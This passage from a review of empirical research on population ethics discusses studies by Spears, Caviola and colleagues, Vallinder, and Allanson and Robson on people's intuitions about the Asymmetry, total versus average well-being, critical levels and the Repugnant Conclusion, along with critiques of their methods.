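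Aaron's point about dampeners is harder to answer. Every life contains some pain, so if pain is a reason against creating someone and joy is no reason in favour, it seems that nobody should ever have children. Frick avoids this conclusion by holding that joy can weaken or cancel the reasons against creating a person without being a reason to create one. Suppose a child's life would contain 10 units of pain and 50 units of joy. A totalist sees a net reason of 40 to create the child. On Frick's view, the joy cancels the 10 units of pain but gives no reason to create the child, so the balance is zero.

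A participant who agrees with Frick is unlikely to call the child's joy irrelevant, because without it the child's pain would be a reason not to have the child. They might therefore tick "in favour" while accepting the Asymmetry. Study 3 does not rule this out, because the statement it adds is about other people's well-being, not the child's own pain. Aaron adds that parents may also worry about neglecting duties to the children they already have, even if nobody ends up worse off, and that the new child's joy might reduce that worry too.

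The difference in support between a 7 and a 9 is some evidence against this explanation, because extra joy should change nothing once the pain is fully cancelled. But people may disagree about how much joy it takes to cancel the pain in a life. If some think a 7 is enough and others require a 9, support will be higher at 9 than at 7 even if nobody thinks joy is a reason to create anyone.

Aaron's remaining objection is that Spears did not separate out religious reasons for having children. In Study 2, random assignment should have spread religious participants evenly over the ladder. A belief that every child is a blessing would therefore raise support at every step, and could not easily explain why support rises from one step to the next. Neither Study 2 nor Study 3 shows how much religion contributed to the symmetric answers in Studies 1a and 1b.

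Aaron concludes that the study is invalid and doubts that more answer options would fix it, because people can sense that there is more reason to have a happy child without knowing where that reason comes from. Spears concedes that his paper almost certainly doesn't give the true share of people who find the Asymmetry plausible. He says he wanted to test whether the Asymmetry is a robust and widely shared intuition, and that support for it is only partial whether a quarter, half or three-quarters of people have it. He also asks whether it is a pre-theoretical intuition at all if isolating it takes so much philosophical sophistication.

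This is a fair challenge to philosophers who defend the Asymmetry mainly because it seems obvious. But the same doubt applies to the symmetric view. If ordinary people don't distinguish between a reason to create a child and something that only cancels a reason against creating one, their answers don't show that they think a happy life is a reason in itself.

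## Later experiments on total and average well-being

Spears's income studies left it unclear how happy anyone was, and his ranking study did not specify how many people "many more" meant. Caviola and colleagues addressed both problems in nine experiments with American participants. (Their abstract gives 5,776 participants, but the numbers recruited for the individual experiments add up to 4,776.) Most of the experiments that compare populations use a happiness scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (feeling neither good nor bad) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable).

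### Adding one person

In Study 2a, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people at zero and rated how much better or worse it would be with one more person, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 when the new person was at +100 and 3.08 when the new person was at −100. In Study 2b, each of 369 participants judged only one such addition, either to an empty world or to a world of 10 billion people at zero. Adding the happy person received an average rating of 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one, while adding the unhappy person received 2.38 and 3.14.

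These results support Spears's claim that many people aren't neutral about good lives, and they avoid some of the objections to his surveys about the couple. No parents are involved, so neither a family's joy nor a couple's relief at good news can explain the ratings. If the joy in a life only cancelled its pain, that life would leave the world no better than before. However, Frick's view concerns reasons for action, and these participants were judging outcomes.

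The ratings don't support totalism over averagism, because a person at +100 raises both the total and the average of a world where everyone else is at zero. The difference in ratings between the empty and the full world even suggests some concern for the average. The newcomer adds 100 to the total in both worlds, but the average becomes +100 in the empty world and rises by only a hundred-millionth of a point in a world of 10 billion people.

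More surprisingly, participants thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding the unhappy person was bad. In one of Spears's surveys, people had given the bad life more weight. Caviola and colleagues had also found that people gave suffering more weight. They asked participants what percentage of people must be happy for a world to be better than nothing, and the average answer was about 62%, even when the happiness and suffering were equally intense.

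The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the paper. In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, one of them, Bruers (2025), thinks these results seem contradictory and that the paper overlooks a possible explanation, the wording of the percentage question. Suppose someone thinks a world is neither clearly good nor clearly bad when between 38% and 62% of its people are happy. This person would say that 62% must be happy for the world to be positive, and also that 62% must be unhappy for it to be negative. Participants answered only the question about a positive world, so their answers can't show that they gave suffering more weight.

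Reinstein, who published extracts from both evaluations, reports that Bruers has only weak confidence that people reject neutrality and the Asymmetry. People's judgments may depend on which other populations are available. Someone might welcome one extra happy person when considering that addition alone, but hesitate on learning that a series of such additions leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Studies 2a and 2b did not test for this effect.

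### From thousands to billions

Study 3a is the closest to Spears's ranking of six populations. Its 789 participants compared two civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. The people in both were either all happy or all unhappy. The instructions ruled out overpopulation and resource depletion, and each civilisation had several Earth-like planets. Participants then compared civilisations of the same two sizes in which everyone had a neutral life. In the table, 1 is a strong preference for the smaller population, 4 is no preference and 7 is a strong preference for the larger one.

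| Lives | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

The preference for more happy people reverses in the last column. The reversal is statistically significant but small, at 0.14 standard deviations, and individual answers varied widely.

The row for neutral lives helps to explain it. Totalists and averagists should both be indifferent to the number of neutral lives, yet ratings of the larger neutral population fell by 1.17 points from the first column to the last. Ratings of the larger happy population fell by 1.41 points, so most of that fall probably reflects a dislike of very large populations rather than a change in how much people value happiness. At every size, participants rated the larger population higher when its people were happy than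 when they were neutral. The comparison is rough because the neutral ratings also include those from people who had just judged unhappy populations.

Given this result, more of Spears's participants might have ranked the larger population of good or excellent lives higher if he had asked about towns instead of populations of 10 billion or more. Study 3a supports his finding that people object more consistently to additional bad lives, since its participants preferred fewer unhappy people at every population size.

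Aron Vallinder's 2019 attitude survey on the long-term future asked 403 college-educated Americans to choose between the same two sizes, 1 billion and 10 billion. Their average answer was 3.56 on a similar scale, although they had just read a passage arguing that more people would be better. Seventy-four strongly preferred the smaller civilisation, 34 the larger one, and 125 were indifferent.

Many of them seem not to have judged the scenario as Vallinder intended. The 74 mentioned resources and crowding most often, although they had been told there was no overpopulation or resource depletion. Vallinder thought this could not also explain the indifferent answers. But a reader of the survey pointed out that someone who would welcome more happy people and can't stop worrying about crowding may end up indifferent. Of the 34 on the other side, 23 gave the larger number of happy people as a reason.

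Caviola and colleagues also asked for the ideal size of each civilisation. The median answer was 1.5 million for a happy one and 100 for an unhappy one, although zero would seem to be the obvious answer for the latter. Perhaps participants wanted humanity to continue even if its people were unhappy. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found some support for this in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*. People preferred a humanity that lasted 300,000 years with 1 million people alive at a time to a shorter-lived one with more people alive at a time. Answers about population size may therefore reflect values other than well-being.

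### The average against the total

In Study 3b, the populations had the same total well-being but different averages. The 825 participants chose, for example, between 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40, each totaling 240,000. A totalist would be indifferent, but participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier population. Their mean response was 2.28, where 4 meant no preference. When the levels were −60 and −40, they had a similarly strong preference for the 6,000 people at −40, who each suffered less.

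A critical level can explain the choice between happy populations. With a level of 10, the smaller population scores 200,000 and the larger 180,000. But the same level gives −280,000 for the 4,000 people at −60 and −300,000 for the 6,000 at −40, so the population that participants rejected scores higher. Concern for the average explains both choices. Giving more weight to steps near the ends of the scale also explains them, because +60 is then more than one and a half times as good as +40.

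Only 47% of participants recognised that the totals were equal, and about a third or fewer could calculate them. In *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), an anonymous evaluator asks whether such answers express moral intuitions or are random behaviour by people whom the researchers forced into a utilitarian framework. However, random answers would have averaged about 4, and the preference remained among participants who got all the arithmetic right. The evaluator argues more convincingly that the experiments screened out people who rejected the researchers' assumptions, perhaps for good reasons.

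In Study 3c, the population with the higher average well-being had the lower total. The 461 participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with a larger but less happy population, or made the equivalent comparison for unhappy people. Half were asked to follow their first reaction and half to think long and hard. The table shows the answers about happy people, where a rating above 4 favours the larger population.

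| Larger population | Its total, compared with 1,000 people at +100 | First reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at +90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at +70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at +50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at +50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at +50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants accepted a 10-point fall in average well-being in return for many more people, as Spears's conclusion about small falls would suggest. They mostly refused a 50-point fall, even for a population a million times as large. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people require a minimum average, apparently above +50, and that no number of additional people can make up for falling below it. A critical level above +50 would lead to the same refusal.

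Some participants misunderstood the zero point even on a scale that labelled it. Of the 622 people recruited, 159 failed a question about how someone at zero feels, and 96 of these thought the person would be extremely unhappy. For them, +50 may have meant a mediocre life. The published averages exclude these people, but including them produced the same pattern.

Participants told to reflect favoured the better total more than those told to answer quickly. This supports Spears's ideas about deliberate thinking more than his own results with the Cognitive Reflection Test did. But there was no group without instructions, so it is unclear whether thinking hard made people more totalist or answering hastily made them less so. The effect may also come from how the question presented the numbers, since participants could read each average directly but had to multiply to find the total. Caviola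 and colleagues accept that people might rely on totals instinctively if the totals were easier to see.

Women were more averagist than men when answering quickly (3.52 for women, 4.23 for men) but not after reflection (3.99 and 3.93). A fixed difference in values is therefore not the obvious explanation, and Study 3d found no significant difference between men and women.

In Study 3d, some of the 482 participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people with well-being of −100 with one that had the same population plus another 1,000 people at −90. The second civilisation has almost twice as much suffering, but its average is −95 instead of −100, and participants on average preferred it. They preferred it more strongly when the additional people were at −50 or −10. Reflection did not significantly change their answers about unhappy populations. In the version with happy people, participants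 tended to reject adding 1,000 people at +10, whose lives were worth living, because these people would lower the average.

Asked directly, these participants said that it would be bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if they would be less unhappy than the average, so the main task does not establish that participants approve of creating people who suffer. In that task, they were choosing which of two complete civilisations should exist, and may have compared the general condition of each without thinking of the second thousand people as an addition. Still, Study 3d shows that the preference for fewer bad lives can give way when the larger population has the better average.

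### Estimating each person's view

In the extracts that Reinstein published, the anonymous evaluator also calls it a statistical fallacy to report what "people believe" from an average. An average of about 4 in Study 3c could come from a group in which everyone is indifferent, or from equal numbers of totalists and averagists. The answers were widely spread, which suggests real disagreement.

Allanson and Robson tried to estimate each participant's view separately. Their paper, *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics*, appeared online in January 2026 in the same journal as Spears's 2017 paper. They asked 115 British adults to divide a limited budget between two groups of people, and the money determined each group's health on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone in both groups lived for 80 years. The groups differed in size, in initial health and in how much health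 a unit of the budget bought.

Both groups existed in the first ten rounds. In the other twelve, the second group existed only if the participant ticked a box, and it started with a health of zero. Improving its health left less for the first group. Participants created the second group in 769 of 1,380 such decisions, or about 56%. The study's total of 5,060 observations counts both groups in all 22 rounds.

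Allanson and Robson assume that each participant is trying to maximise

*W* = *N*^β × (*h* − τ),

where *N* is the number of people and *h* is a measure of their health that takes account of inequality. If everyone had health *h*, the participant would consider the situation exactly as good as the actual, unequal one. It is calculated as

*h* = (average of *h*ᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)),

where *h*ᵢ is the health of person *i*.

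The parameter ε measures aversion to inequality. Suppose half the people have a health of 60 and half have 40. When ε is 0, *h* is the ordinary average, 50. When ε is 2, *h* is 48, and when ε is 31.1, the study's median estimate, *h* is about 41. The median participant therefore gave nearly all the weight to the worse-off group.

The parameter β measures concern for the total as opposed to the average, and τ is the critical level. When β is 0, population size has no effect on the value, and when β is 1, doubling the population doubles its value. Suppose that 3 million people have a health of 60, that 2 million more would have 40, and that the participant doesn't mind inequality. Adding the second group lowers the average from 60 to 52, so a participant with β at 0 would not create it. With β at 1 and τ at 0, the value rises from 180 to 260 million, so creating the group is an improvement.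 If β is still 1 but τ is 45, the value falls from 45 to 35 million.

A majority vote on this one choice could not distinguish an averagist from someone with a high critical level, because both would vote against the second group. Varying that group's size and potential health over twelve rounds can distinguish them, since someone with a high critical level should accept a large group once its people can be healthy enough, even if the average falls slightly. Researchers can also use the individual estimates to predict how participants would vote on policies the experiment did not include.

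The model fitted 79 of the 115 participants well enough to use. Of these, 63.3% maximised total well-being, 21.5% average well-being and 15.2% a mixture of the two. The largest subgroup, 39.2% of the 79, maximised the total with a critical level of zero. This supports Spears's finding that population size matters to many people, even when having more people makes others worse off.

These participants are not totalists in the usual sense, though, because "maximising total welfare" here means maximising a total that includes a heavy penalty for inequality. Suppose three people have health of 40, 50 and 60, and a fourth could exist with a health of 10. Total health would rise from 150 to 160, but for someone with the median aversion to inequality (β = 1, τ = 0), the formula's value would fall from about 124 to 42. Allanson and Robson predict that none of the 79 participants would choose the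 population of four if the population of three were also an option.

They also used the formula to test the Repugnant Conclusion. For 53% of the 79 participants, no number of additional people with a health of 1 would make a population better than the alternatives, while for the rest some number would. No participant faced this choice, and the formula may be a poor guide to cases so far from the ones they did face.

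The estimates of the critical level, τ, are less reliable. For averagists, β is 0 and τ cancels out of the comparison between creating a group and not creating it, so τ can't be estimated from their choices. Yet 16 of the 17 averagists are included in the 54.4% of participants with an estimated critical level above zero. Of the other 62 participants, 35 had an estimated critical level of zero and 27 had a higher one.

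Participants' own statements fit these estimates badly. When asked for the minimum health at which they would bring a person into existence, they gave an average of 48, and only about 4% gave an answer below 10. One reason may be that the model estimates β, τ and the amount of error in a person's choices from twelve yes-or-no decisions. It also has no parameter for giving priority to people who already exist, so someone who refused to create the second group out of loyalty to the first could look like an averagist.

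The sample is also too small to give precise shares for the public. The 39.2% represents 31 people, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 28% to 50%. Each category has too few people to reliably compare groups such as men and women or religious and non-religious people. All the participants were British members of an online survey panel, and 60% had a university degree, so the results may not hold for other countries or even for Britain as a whole.
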